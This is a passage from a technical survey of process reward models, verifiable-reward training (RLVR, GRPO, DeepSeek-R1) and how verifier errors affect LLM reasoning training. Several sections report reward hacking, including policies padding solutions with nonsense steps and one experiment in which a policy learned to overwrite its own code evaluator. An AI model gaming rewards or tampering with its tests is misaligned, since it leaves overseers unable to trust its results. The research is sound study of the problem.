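A Monte Carlo label estimates how likely a particular model is to reach the correct answer from a given step. In the sum 16/64 + 1/4, a model that has cancelled the sixes to get 1/4 will almost always go on to reach the correct answer, 1/2, so the invalid step gets a label near 1. The model may also notice and repair an earlier mistake, which gives the mistake a high label too. Conversely, a correct step gets a 0 if it leads to algebra the model cannot do, because all the continuations fail.

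A stronger completer reaches the right answer from more of the correct steps, but also from more of the wrong ones. Sampling more continuations does not solve this, since it only gives a more precise estimate of the completer's chance of success, which is not the same as whether the step is correct. It can even make hard labels worse, because a step gets a 0 only if every continuation fails. With 64 continuations instead of eight, a step with a one-in-eight chance of success will almost never get a 0, whether or not it is correct.

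Wang, Li and colleagues marked 160 steps from GSM8K solutions by hand. With four continuations per step, the hard labels agreed with their marks 86% of the time. As they sampled more continuations, the hard labels agreed less often, while the soft labels kept moving closer to the human marks. The model that wrote the continuations did much better when its training data had included the questions, so the labels may be least reliable on unfamiliar problems.

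Agreement is much lower on harder problems. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared hard labels with the human marks in PRM800K's test set, using seven completers from the Qwen2.5 family. The labels matched 61.0% to 66.5% of the time. Using a larger model did not help. A general-purpose model with 32 billion parameters reached 63.1%, while a model specialised for mathematics with 1.5 billion reached 66.5%.

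### Cheaper searches and better-aimed rewards

*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* introduced OmegaPRM, which uses binary search to find the first error in a solution without checking every step. In a 16-step solution, the completer starts from step 8. If any continuation reaches the correct answer, the search assumes that the first eight steps are sound and moves to step 12; otherwise it moves to step 4. With eight continuations per check, four checks take 32 continuations, while checking every step would take 128. The method stores the continuations in a tree so that later searches can reuse them. If the first eight steps contain an error but even one continuation from step 8 still reaches the correct answer, the search looks for the error in the wrong half.

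Another refinement rewards progress. On an easy problem, a step that merely restates the question may have a soft label of 0.9, because the chance of success was already 0.9 before it. Setlur and colleagues' process advantage verifiers therefore include the change in that chance. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, give the reward for step $i$ as

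$$r_i = Q^{\pi}_i + \alpha\,\big(Q^{\mu}_i - Q^{\mu}_{i-1}\big)$$

Here $Q_i$ is the share of continuations that succeed after step $i$. The policy in training, $\pi$, generates the continuations for the first term, and a separate model, $\mu$, generates those for the change. The constant $\alpha$ is the weight on the change. If the numbers in the example above had come from $\mu$, the change at step 4 would be −0.625.

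Rewarding only the change has a useful mathematical property. Added up over a whole solution, the changes cancel except for the final result minus the chance of success at the start:

$$\sum_{i}\big(Q^{\mu}_i - Q^{\mu}_{i-1}\big) = \text{result} - Q^{\mu}_0$$

The policy therefore cannot raise the total by adding idle steps. If the reward were $Q$ itself, every idle step inserted after step 3 would earn another 0.75. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* proves more generally that the advantage function of any policy can serve as an optimal process reward, and that using $Q$ can lead to a worse policy. The formula above still contains $Q^{\pi}_i$, so the guarantee applies only to its second term.

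PRIME, a method by Cui and colleagues (2025), derives step rewards from outcome labels without sampling continuations. It builds on work by Yuan and colleagues that, as Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, explain, gives an ORM a special form so that its scores for partial answers can be read as step values. The ORM is a language model, $\pi_\phi$, whose score for a solution is the same log ratio that DPO uses:

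$$r(y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi_\phi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \sum_t \beta \ln\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

Training raises this score for solutions with right answers and lowers it for the others. Because the score is a sum over tokens, finding each step's share takes no extra work, and developers can keep updating the reward model as the policy changes. But an outcome label constrains only the total, so many ways of dividing that total among the steps fit the same label.

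Lee and colleagues also avoid continuations. They measure how much a step raises the log probability that a model gives to the right answer, then subtract the average rise for several wrong answers. If a step raises the right answer's log probability by 1.2 and the wrong answers' by an average of 0.3, its reward is 0.9. Producing these labels took 84% less time and 98% fewer generated tokens than Monte Carlo labelling.

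In the same comparison, Monte Carlo labels led to a score of 38.8 on PRMBench, a test of step-level judgement. Process advantage labels led to 49.6, with 2.4 times as many tokens, and the new labels led to 58.8. The new labels still need the right answer and reward a step for leading towards it, so the digit-cancelling would do well under this method too.

### Tests against human marks

ProcessBench, which Zheng and colleagues published in its final form in 2025, made it possible to compare all these methods with human judgement. It contains solutions by various language models to problems from four datasets, ranging from grade-school to olympiad level. For each solution, people marked the first wrong step or recorded that there was none. A PRM's score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions, where it must find the exact step, and its accuracy on sound ones:

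$$F_1 = \frac{2\,a_{\text{flawed}}\,a_{\text{sound}}}{a_{\text{flawed}} + a_{\text{sound}}}$$

A model that approves everything scores 0, because it never finds an error. Math-Shepherd's PRM came fairly close to approving everything on the GSM8K solutions. It recognised 91.7% of the sound ones but found the error in only 32.4% of the flawed ones, for a score of 47.9.

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba similarly concluded that a step is not necessarily correct just because a model can reach the right answer from it. To address this, they used consensus filtering, which keeps a sampled label only when a strong language model that reads the solution agrees with the label.

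To avoid crediting mistakes that were later repaired, Xie and colleagues used a small language model to check whether each successful continuation explicitly corrected the step under test. If it did, the continuation counted as a failure for that step. Agreement with the human marks then rose to between 67% and 71%. To handle correct steps from which the completer had failed to reach the right answer, the researchers trained a PRM on the improved labels, replaced any label that differed strongly from the PRM's prediction, and trained again. This works only if the PRM's confident disagreements are mostly right, and an error common in the labels could survive every round.

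The table gives average ProcessBench scores for PRMs built on 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math models. They differ mainly in their training labels.

| Source of the step labels | Average score |
|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd's continuations | 28.9 |
| Xie and colleagues' continuations | 30.4 |
| The same, with repaired mistakes counted as failures | 44.3 |
| People (PRM800K) | 56.5 |
| Xie and colleagues' full method | 57.4 |
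| The Qwen team's labels, filtered by a strong model | 73.5 |

Human labels were nearly twice as good as raw sampled ones by this measure, but the filtered labels were better than both. The Qwen team also used 1.5 million solutions, compared with Xie and colleagues' 128,000, so filtering may not explain the whole difference.

PRMs that score very differently on ProcessBench can perform almost equally when they only have to choose an answer. Gadetsky and colleagues had several PRMs choose among eight solutions by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model. At least one of the eight was right for 69.1% of the problems. Math-Shepherd's PRM chose correctly for 60.4% and the Qwen team's for 60.6%. When a good policy generates the solutions, wrong ones may be easy to reject without locating the error. Locating it matters more when the PRM's scores are used to reward individual steps.

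All of these tests stop at the first error, which is a poor fit for models that correct themselves. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, give each step two probabilities instead of one. The break probability $\alpha_t$ is the chance that step $t$ spoils valid reasoning, and the repair probability $\beta_t$ is the chance that it puts right an earlier mistake. The chance that the reasoning is valid after the step is

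$$p_t = p_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t) + (1-p_{t-1})\,\beta_t$$

If $p$ was 0.9 and a bad step has $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.1$, $p$ falls to 0.19. If the next step corrects the mistake, with $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.9$, $p$ recovers to 0.91. The training data combined a fifth of PRM800K with a much larger set of solutions labelled only by outcome. PRM800K's labels end at the first error, so the model must learn about repairs mainly from the outcome labels. Reinforcement learning with the model's rewards gave results 2.1% better on average than with the Qwen team's PRM.

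### Learning to judge steps from outcomes alone

DeepMind's 2022 ORM partly learned to judge steps, although its training labels covered only final answers. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, strengthened this effect by having the reward model reason in writing. In their method, TIPS, a language model reads a complete solution, writes out its checks, labels every step, and then predicts whether the final result is right. The reward depends only on this prediction, but training reinforces everything the model wrote before it.

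Training on 3,200 solutions labelled right or wrong raised the average ProcessBench score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 60.3 to 85.2. It scored higher than GPT-5.4 (79.4) and Claude Opus 4.7 (79.3), which the researchers tested without special training, but lower than OpenAI's o1-mini (87.9). Older ways of learning from outcomes scored far lower, with PRIME's first reward model at 34.5 and Yuan and colleagues' method at 41.5 despite using 197,000 solutions.

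The written checks were essential. When a similar Qwen3 model had to give its labels at once, training improved its score by 0.7 points, compared with 13.9 with written checks. Fan and colleagues explain why with a lower bound on how much the written reasoning $Z$ must contain about the true step labels $Y$:

$$I(Z;Y \mid R) \;\ge\; H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y,R)$$

$R$ is the information the model has before it starts to reason, and $D$ is whether the solution is right. The first term on the right is the model's uncertainty about $D$ at that point. The second depends on how often the model's final verdict is wrong, and the third is the uncertainty that would remain given every step label.

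Suppose the model starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about whether the solution is right and ends with a wrong verdict 10% of the time, which leaves 0.47 bits. In maths, the step labels nearly determine whether the solution is right, so the last term might be 0.1 bits, and the reasoning must contain at least 0.43 bits of information about the steps. If an AI agent fails because it forgot to do something, every step it took may be correct, and the last term might be 0.5 bits. The guaranteed minimum is then only 0.03 bits. The experiments fit this pattern, since the same model gained only 5.4 points on a test with agent tasks.

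The bound applies to information in the reasoning and does not guarantee that the printed step labels are right. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model, kept improving in its verdicts on whole solutions, while its step judgements peaked early and then got worse. It had apparently learned to recognise bad solutions without locating the error. A developer with no human labels to test against could easily miss this, although Fan and colleagues found that responses get shorter after the verdicts stop improving, which is a warning sign.

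Gadetsky and colleagues use neither step labels nor an answer key. To score a candidate labelling of a solution, they insert a plus sign after each step it treats as correct and a minus sign after the first step it treats as wrong, then multiply the probabilities a language model assigns to these signs. If the model assigns 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 to the plus signs after steps 1 to 3, and 0.7 to the minus sign after step 4, the labelling scores 0.45. Placing the first error at step 3 would score only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.16.

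Several solutions go into one long text so that the signs on earlier solutions serve as examples for later ones. A PRM then learns to choose labellings with high joint scores. The joint score could also be high simply because every solution had its error at the same position, so the researchers had to correct for that.

The resulting PRM averaged about 48 on ProcessBench, compared with 37 for the same model scoring each solution separately. It is well behind the Qwen team's PRM at finding errors. It also cannot be expected to catch mistakes that the underlying language model consistently rates as sound reasoning, since nothing outside the model corrects those ratings.

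### Is outcome supervision harder in principle?

These results leave open whether step labels contain something that outcome labels could never supply. The theorem of Jia, Rakhlin and Xie in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* suggests that they do not, since the extra data that outcome supervision needs grows at most polynomially with the number of steps. The researchers conclude that any gap seen in practice probably comes from the algorithms. Their bound depends on the coverage term

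$$C = \max_h\, \sup_{s,a}\, \frac{d^{\pi}(s_h,a_h)}{d^{\text{data}}(s_h,a_h)}$$

The numerator is how often the new policy reaches situation $s$ at step $h$ and takes step $a$ there, and the denominator is how often this happens in the data. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two options each. The data come from choosing evenly at random between the options, and the new policy always takes the first. If the situation at each step does not depend on earlier choices, $C$ is only 2, while the ratio for whole solutions is $2^{20}$, or about a million. Earlier theory seemed to require the ratio for whole solutions to be small, but the theorem shows that a small $C$ is enough.

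For a language model, however, the situation is normally the whole text so far. Every text has exactly one history, so at the last step the two ratios are equal, and $C$ is also about a million. The theorem still holds, but it guarantees little unless different texts can count as the same situation, for example when they have reached the same intermediate result.

Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, studies a setting in which coverage does get exponentially worse with length, and reaches the opposite conclusion. Each later step blurs the difference between a good and a bad early step by a factor $\eta$, so the number of samples needed to judge an early step grows exponentially with the number of steps after it. With $n$ outcomes and an initial signal of strength $\Delta^2$, Emadi's worked examples correspond to a limit of roughly

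$$H_{\text{crit}} \approx \frac{\ln(n\Delta^2)}{\ln(1/\eta)}$$

For 10,000 outcomes, $\Delta^2 = 0.2$ and $\eta = 0.85$, the limit is about 47 steps. Doubling the data adds only about four steps. If $\eta$ is 0.90 instead, the limit is 72. Sampling many solutions to the same problem helps only a little, because their results are correlated.

The two results differ in their assumptions and in the learner's goal. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie want a policy with a high total reward, while Emadi wants to know whether a particular early step was good. If an early step barely affects the result, outcomes reveal little about it, but a policy that gets it wrong also loses little reward. The exponential barrier therefore matters most to developers who care about sound reasoning for its own sake. The barrier also depends on $\eta$, and the signal may hardly fade in a calculation where one wrong number spoils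 everything after it.

Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, claims a smaller gap for models that learn to check solutions instead of writing them. By Guo's account, outcome supervision needs about $n/\ln n$ times as many examples as process supervision for solutions with $n$ steps, which is 6.7 times as many for 20 steps and 21.7 times for 100. The claim assumes that models can reach the same answers by different reasoning. Guo notes that it is compatible with the result of Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, which allows a polynomial factor.

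As written, the theorem does not establish this ratio. Its two error bounds for $T$ examples differ only in that one contains $\ln T$ and the other $\ln(T/n)$. With 10,000 examples and $n = 20$ steps, the logarithms differ by a factor of about 1.5. Guo also accepts that the bounds are not useful at the size of real models. An experiment on MATH provides better evidence. Solutions there averaged about 14 steps, and outcome supervision needed 4.8 times as many examples to reach the same error rate.

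### Why DeepSeek abandoned process reward models

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model largely through RLVR, and its 2025 report described a failed early attempt to use PRMs. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek gave three reasons: it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning, it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct, and a PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and has to be retrained. The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) extends the last objection to all neural reward models for reasoning tasks, whether they judge outcomes or steps, and adds that retraining takes a lot of computing power and complicates the whole process.

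The claim that steps are hard to label has held up well, since labels made by sampling match human marks poorly. Defining a step has become harder since then, because reasoning models often try an idea, doubt it and go back. The revised paper supports its warning about reward hacking with a graph that shows reward rising as programming skill falls. That graph is for a helpfulness reward model, so it is not direct evidence about PRMs.

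Other researchers did observe the problem with PRMs. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) reports that policies trained on PRM rewards learned to write nonsense or unnecessary steps. The researchers reduced this by limiting how much reward a step could earn and by using differences between step rewards, which keeps the total bounded however many steps the policy writes. The experiments used models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, far smaller than R1.

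Cheng and colleagues changed how step scores are combined so that a solution's score is roughly that of its worst step. Under their method, PURE, a policy cannot make up for a bad step by adding easy good ones. According to Gadetsky and colleagues, this only delayed reward hacking. Cheng and colleagues recommend adding a reward from an automatic verifier on a tenth of the problems.

Gadetsky and colleagues used PURE to compare their unsupervised PRM with one trained on PRM800K's human labels. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the run with the supervised PRM collapsed in under 50 updates, while the run with the unsupervised one finished without visible reward hacking. For the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, training on the unsupervised PRM raised average accuracy on three maths tests to 47.3%, compared with 43.2% for training on a verifier's reward. A general Qwen2.5 model, however, eventually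 exploited both PRMs.

"Inevitably" is therefore too strong for runs of this length, but the danger is real, and accuracy on human marks does not predict it well. The researchers have not fully explained why the unsupervised PRM is more robust, so developers can't yet assume that the same advantage will appear with other models or longer training.

### Letting the verifier decide when step rewards count

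A more cautious approach uses the PRM only where an automatic verifier provides no signal. If a policy solves a problem 5% of the time, all eight rollouts in a group will fail about 66% of the time, and the policy learns nothing from their equal rewards. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) found that this happened for 45.6% of MATH problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. After one pass of ordinary training, the figure was still 39.9%.

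VeriGate does not use the PRM when a group contains both right and wrong answers. If every rollout fails, each step receives the sum of its own PRM score and those of all later steps in the rollout. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 become 1.9, 1.0 and 0.2. The system then subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation to get an advantage for each step. The policy can therefore still learn from a failed solution with a promising start.

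Agrawal and colleagues report that average accuracy on six benchmarks rose by about 20% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one. When they used a PRM's overall score as the only reward, that score rose while the share of correct answers stayed flat. VeriGate reduced this reward hacking, partly because a habit that raises all the summed rewards by the same amount, or multiplies them by the same factor, leaves the advantages unchanged.

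Training may also favour openings that lead to long answers. If every step in two failed solutions scores 0.5, the opening step receives 6.0 in a 12-step solution but only 2.0 in a 4-step one. The gate also relies on the PRM for the hardest problems, where its scores were least reliable in the researchers' own tests. Many correct solutions to a difficult set of competition problems got low scores.

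A gate can also do the reverse and grant step rewards only when the verifier accepts the final answer. Persuasive steps towards a wrong answer then get no reward, and a solution that is right by luck, like the fraction sum with its cancelled digits, can get less than a sound one. This would address DeepSeek's worry about exploited rewards more directly than VeriGate does. But the policy would still learn nothing from problems on which every rollout fails, and any solution the verifier wrongly accepts would also get step rewards.

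## 2024 to 2026: rewards from automatic checks and the effect of their errors

Where a program can check the answer, developers can do without a reward model altogether. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of open language models, gave this approach the name RLVR. The method keeps the objective of RLHF, including the KL penalty, but the reward now comes from a fixed rule:

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} 10 & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

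DeepMind's 2022 maths study had already used answer matching for expert iteration. The Tülu researchers made it a regular stage in training a general-purpose model, after demonstrations and DPO.

They used about 30,000 prompts with three kinds of check. For GSM8K problems, a program extracted the last number in the answer and compared it with the key. For MATH problems, a more flexible matcher did the same with formulas. The remaining prompts were ordinary requests with an added constraint, such as a minimum number of paragraphs, and each type of constraint had its own checking function.

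The gains were modest and mostly limited to the tasks the programs checked. The 8-billion-parameter model improved from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K, from 42.0% to 43.7% on MATH and from 81.1% to 82.4% on a test of following constraints, but its average over a wider set of tests rose only from 64.4 to 64.8. Adding a reward model's score to the verifier's score made the results noisier. When the researchers weakened the KL penalty, the policy moved further from its starting point and its average score usually fell, so over-optimisation can occur even without a reward model.

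### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek used RLVR on a much larger scale and initially skipped the demonstrations. *DeepSeek-R1* describes training a pretrained model with two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning between a pair of markers. DeepSeek called the resulting policy R1-Zero. Each training step used 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions, so the full run of 10,400 steps produced about 5.3 million rollouts, and no person had to score any of them.

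The reasoning data for the R1 models consisted of 26,000 maths problems, 17,000 programming problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. The researchers left out mathematical proofs because it was hard to determine whether they were correct.

On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers became much longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common, although nobody had shown it how to check its own work. But the starting model's pretraining text contained plenty of reasoning, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. RLVR strengthened behaviour that the model could already produce at least occasionally.

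### What GRPO does with passes and failures

DeepSeek trained its models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which keeps PPO's clipping but drops the value model. A value model has to predict the final reward from an unfinished answer, which is difficult when the policy may later revise what it has written. GRPO instead compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt, using the advantage formula given at the start, $A_i = (r_i - \mu)/\sigma$. If a share $p$ of the group is correct and the rewards are 1 and 0, the advantages are

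$$A_{\text{correct}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

For a group of eight rollouts, this gives:

| Correct out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A group with equal rewards still gives no signal, but a single verifier error can make the group push the policy strongly in the wrong direction. If all eight rollouts are wrong and the verifier accepts one by mistake, that rollout gets +2.65, the strongest push in the table. The verifier can also reject one rollout for its formatting when all eight are right, and that rollout gets −2.65. False positives therefore have the most influence on problems that the policy cannot yet solve.

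### Preference rewards return

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For R1, the researchers began with several thousand conversational demonstrations and added a reward for the share of words in the right language. The reward slightly reduced performance on programming, but people found the reasoning easier to read. After further training on about 800,000 examples, a final stage of reinforcement learning combined automatic checks for reasoning tasks with reward models for helpfulness and safety.

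Another DeepSeek model, V3, supplied the preferences used to train the helpfulness model, judging each pair of answers four times with the order shuffled. The researchers kept only pairs with a clear winner, 66,000 in all, and made sure that preferred and rejected answers had similar lengths overall. They used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training against them could lead to reward hacking.

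The last training stage made little difference to R1's maths results but raised its score on Arena-Hard from 75.6 to 92.3 and on AlpacaEval 2.0, another test of general requests, from 62.1 to 87.6. Language models judge the answers in both tests, and V3 had chosen the training preferences using Arena-Hard's judging format. Part of the gain may therefore reflect the kinds of answer that such judges tend to score highly.

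DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, solved 79.8% of the AIME problems and 97.3% of a MATH test set, and did better than 96.3% of human competitors on the programming site Codeforces. These results roughly matched those of OpenAI's o1. Newer models have since overtaken both, but R1 showed that rewards from simple programs could support very large gains in reasoning.

### How automatic checks go wrong

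The R1 researchers credited their results partly to a reliable verifier. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and found that verifiers' reliability varies widely, even among programs that do the same job.

| Error | Example | A measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer rejected | The key has the same formula in another form | 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers in one audit were correct |
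| Right answer, wrong method | A policy lists the answers case by case instead of finding the rule | Up to 74% of hard tasks for one model on a logic benchmark |
| Thin test suite | A faulty program passes every test | 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, under deliberate attack |
| Wrong answer key | The stored answer is false | 62% of a sample of database questions |
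| Model judge fooled | The answer contains only a generic opening phrase or a symbol | 80.6% of such answers accepted by Llama-3-70B, on average |

Programs that match answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones. In maths, they recognised 86% to 93% of correct answers on average, but on general science questions only 35% to 58%. The error rate also depends on the program's settings. One audit rewrote answer keys in equivalent forms, and four configurations of common maths verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers.

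Model judges more often make the opposite error, accepting wrong answers. On one set of MATH problems, a model judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, while a rule-based program accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. There are exceptions, including a maths reward model that accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39% of correct ones.

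Even a proof checker such as Lean certifies only that a proof establishes a formal statement, not that the statement expresses the intended problem. If someone translates a problem into a trivially true statement, the policy can earn the reward without solving the intended problem.

A judge may miss more wrong answers as the policy improves during training, so error rates measured beforehand may not hold. In one study, a judge without an answer key caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one, presumably because the strong model's mistakes were more convincing.

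### When wrong programs pass the tests

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured how small test suites affect training. MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, has about three tests per task, and an extended version adds about 105 more per task. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 tasks in ten otherwise identical runs, five using the original tests as the reward and five using only the additional ones.

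The thin tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. But on new tasks the two groups of policies ended only 0.20 points apart, and Zhang could rule out an average loss of more than about 0.75 points. The gap was this small even though 48% of 2,821 rewarded programs that the extra tests rejected were actually wrong.

The policy seems not to have learned to exploit the thin tests. Wrong programs passed about as often at the end of training as at the start, and the untrained model already wrote the same ones. Each error rewarded a specific faulty program on one task, so exploiting it would not have helped on other tasks. Zhang's models were small and trained for only 400 steps, and a stronger policy might find a more general weakness.

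Gupta and Joshi review other experiments in which policies learned to tamper with their evaluation. In one from 2026, Wu and Tang let a policy overwrite the program that evaluated its code. Its first attempts failed and became rarer, but later attempts succeeded. Eventually 99.9% of its outputs exploited this weakness, and it solved only 1.2% of the tasks properly. In a similar experiment by Khalifa and colleagues, only two of eight runs with reinforcement learning alone found such an exploit, so a single clean run is weak evidence that a test system is safe. Overwriting the evaluator earns reward on every task, whereas a faulty program that happens to pass its tests earns it on only one. Better tests would not have helped here because the policy could change them, so developers have to prevent the policy from modifying the tests.

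### Flipping the test results at random

The errors in most verifiers are accidental, which makes their effect hard to measure. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) corrupted accurate test results by a known amount. They trained Qwen3 8B, an open model, on 374 MBPP tasks with 16 rollouts per prompt. The reward was the share of unit tests passed. In the main experiment, each time a prompt came up, all the test results for its 16 rollouts had a probability $p$ of being reversed together.

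They then scored the policies with the uncorrupted tests on 90 other tasks. Averaged over two late checks, the clean runs passed 89.0% of the tests. Runs with up to 20% noise came within 1 percentage point of that, and those with 30% noise were about 2 points lower. These estimates are uncertain. At 20% noise, the 95% interval for the difference from the clean runs extends from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The interval accounts only for variation between training runs, not for the choice of tasks.

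Performance fell quickly once noise in the rewards exceeded 30%. The best score in each run averaged 90.0% with clean rewards, 81.7% with 40% noise and 59.9% with 50% noise.

The advantage formula explains most of this. Reversing all the rewards in a group turns each $r_i$ into $1-r_i$, which reverses the sign of every advantage and leaves its size unchanged. The average advantage is therefore

$$(1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A$$

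The same factor, $1-2p$, shrinks the signal from reversed preference labels. The average training signal falls to 60% of its normal strength at 20% noise, to 20% at 40% noise and to zero at 50%. Policies trained with 50% noise still beat the untrained model's 48.7%, probably because the researchers never reversed a penalty for leaving out the code block, so the policies could still learn to format their answers. Because of PPO-style clipping, the actual updates do not shrink exactly in proportion to $1-2p$.

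The same amount of noise lowered scores more when it affected rollouts individually rather than in whole groups. At $p = 10\%$, the best scores were 89.1% when whole groups flipped, 86.4% when single rollouts flipped and 85.4% when single test results flipped. Flipping whole groups leaves 90% of them error-free, but if each of 16 rollouts can flip separately, only about 19% of groups contain no error, and in the others some good answers rank below bad ones. Each kind of individual noise was tested in only two runs, so the size of this difference is uncertain.

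The mix of false negatives and false positives can also affect training, even when $J$, the gap between the average rewards of right and wrong answers, stays the same. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, Rad and colleagues held $J$ at 0.3. The policy scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 when the rewards had no errors.

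### Two model judges

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the test program with language models that read the code and predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy reached 87.1% and stayed near that level. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked early at 70.4% and then fell to 65.2%, although the scores the judge gave kept rising.

Both judges recognised more than 90% of the passing results, but the smaller one was more often wrong when it predicted a pass, so a high rate of recognition is not enough to make a judge a reliable source of reward. Reward rose while quality fell, which resembles the over-optimisation seen with learned reward models. However, each judge had only one run and rated a different policy's outputs, so the problem cannot be traced to a particular property of the smaller judge.

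### Answer keys that are really wrong

Zhu and Kang (2026) reached a much less reassuring conclusion in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. Shao, Li and colleagues had earlier trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open maths model, using its own wrong answers as the answer key. Its accuracy on MATH problems came within 5% of its accuracy after training with correct keys, which suggested that the quality of the keys hardly mattered.

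Zhu and Kang looked at 20 of these supposedly wrong keys and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original key listed only one. In other cases, the matching program had failed to recognise an equivalent expression. They then had GPT-5 Pro list the valid answers to every problem and used a matcher and a model judge to compare them with the supposedly wrong keys. They removed 16.4% of the data, which left 12,769 problems with keys that were almost certainly wrong. They checked a final sample of 100 by hand and found no errors by the judge.

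The model trained on these keys was less accurate than one trained on correct keys, by 9.0% on MATH problems, 10.0% on AIME problems and 8.5% on problems from the AMC, another competition. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Given several attempts at each problem, it also solved fewer problems than the untrained model.

The model generated the wrong answer keys, so they matched mistakes it already tended to make. The model received about two and a half times as much reward from these keys as from correct ones, and training made those mistakes more likely. Wrong keys chosen at random did more harm, leaving accuracy 6.7% to 27.8% below the untrained model's. With random keys, a match is nearly always a lucky guess, and a single match among 16 rollouts gets an advantage of +3.87.

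Zhu and Kang also studied errors that people had made. BIRD is a dataset of questions in ordinary language, each with a database query that should retrieve the answer. In a sample of 600 entries, they found and corrected 372 (62%) that were faulty, with one person proposing each correction and another checking it. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate after training on the original entries than on the corrected ones. This is the more practical result because the errors came with a widely used dataset, although the error rate is unusually high.

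### Why both results can be true

Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 12. If a program reverses the rewards at random 20% of the time, training still favours 12 on about eight of every ten visits to the problem, and the errors partly cancel out. If the answer key wrongly lists 10, every visit favours 10, and more rollouts and longer training only reinforce the wrong answer. Plesner and colleagues state that their experiments do not cover persistent errors like this.

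The amount of error also explains part of the contrast. Zhu and Kang's main figures are for keys that were all wrong. With 10% wrong keys, they measured a loss of only about 1.5%, close to Plesner and colleagues' result at the same rate. At 50%, fixed errors did less damage than random flips. Models trained with half the keys wrong lost roughly 3% to 7%, while flipping half the groups lowered the best scores by 30 points. If half the keys are right, the policy still gets a full-strength signal from those problems, and it learns nothing from the others unless a rollout matches the wrong key. The tasks and models differed, so this comparison is approximate.

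Before training, developers can therefore estimate how often their policy would produce wrong outputs that the verifier rewards. Zhang did this by sampling 16 solutions per task from the untrained model and comparing their results on the thin and extended tests. The tasks with the most false positives were largely those on which the policy later earned undeserved rewards. This check requires a better verifier, but only once and for a small sample.

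### Do random rewards teach anything?

Shao, Li and colleagues reported that random rewards, unrelated to the answer, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH problems by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Zhu and Kang's corrected data undermine the claim that models can learn from wrong answer keys, but they do not explain this result, because random rewards do not use an answer key.

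*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and found that random rewards helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B but gave Llama 3.1 8B little benefit or made it somewhat worse. The paper attributes such results to Qwen having already seen the test problems in its pretraining text. It also found that the Qwen model's starting score depended heavily on the prompt's format. If the format makes the starting score too low, some of the apparent gain is only the model learning to answer in the expected form.

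Another explanation is clipping. With random rewards, positive and negative advantages should cancel out on average, but clipping treats common and rare tokens differently. With a limit of 20%, there is no incentive to raise a token's probability from 2% to above 2.4% in one batch, while a token at 90% can rise to 100% without reaching its limit. Training on random rewards can therefore favour what the policy already tends to write, which may improve accuracy if its usual method is good.

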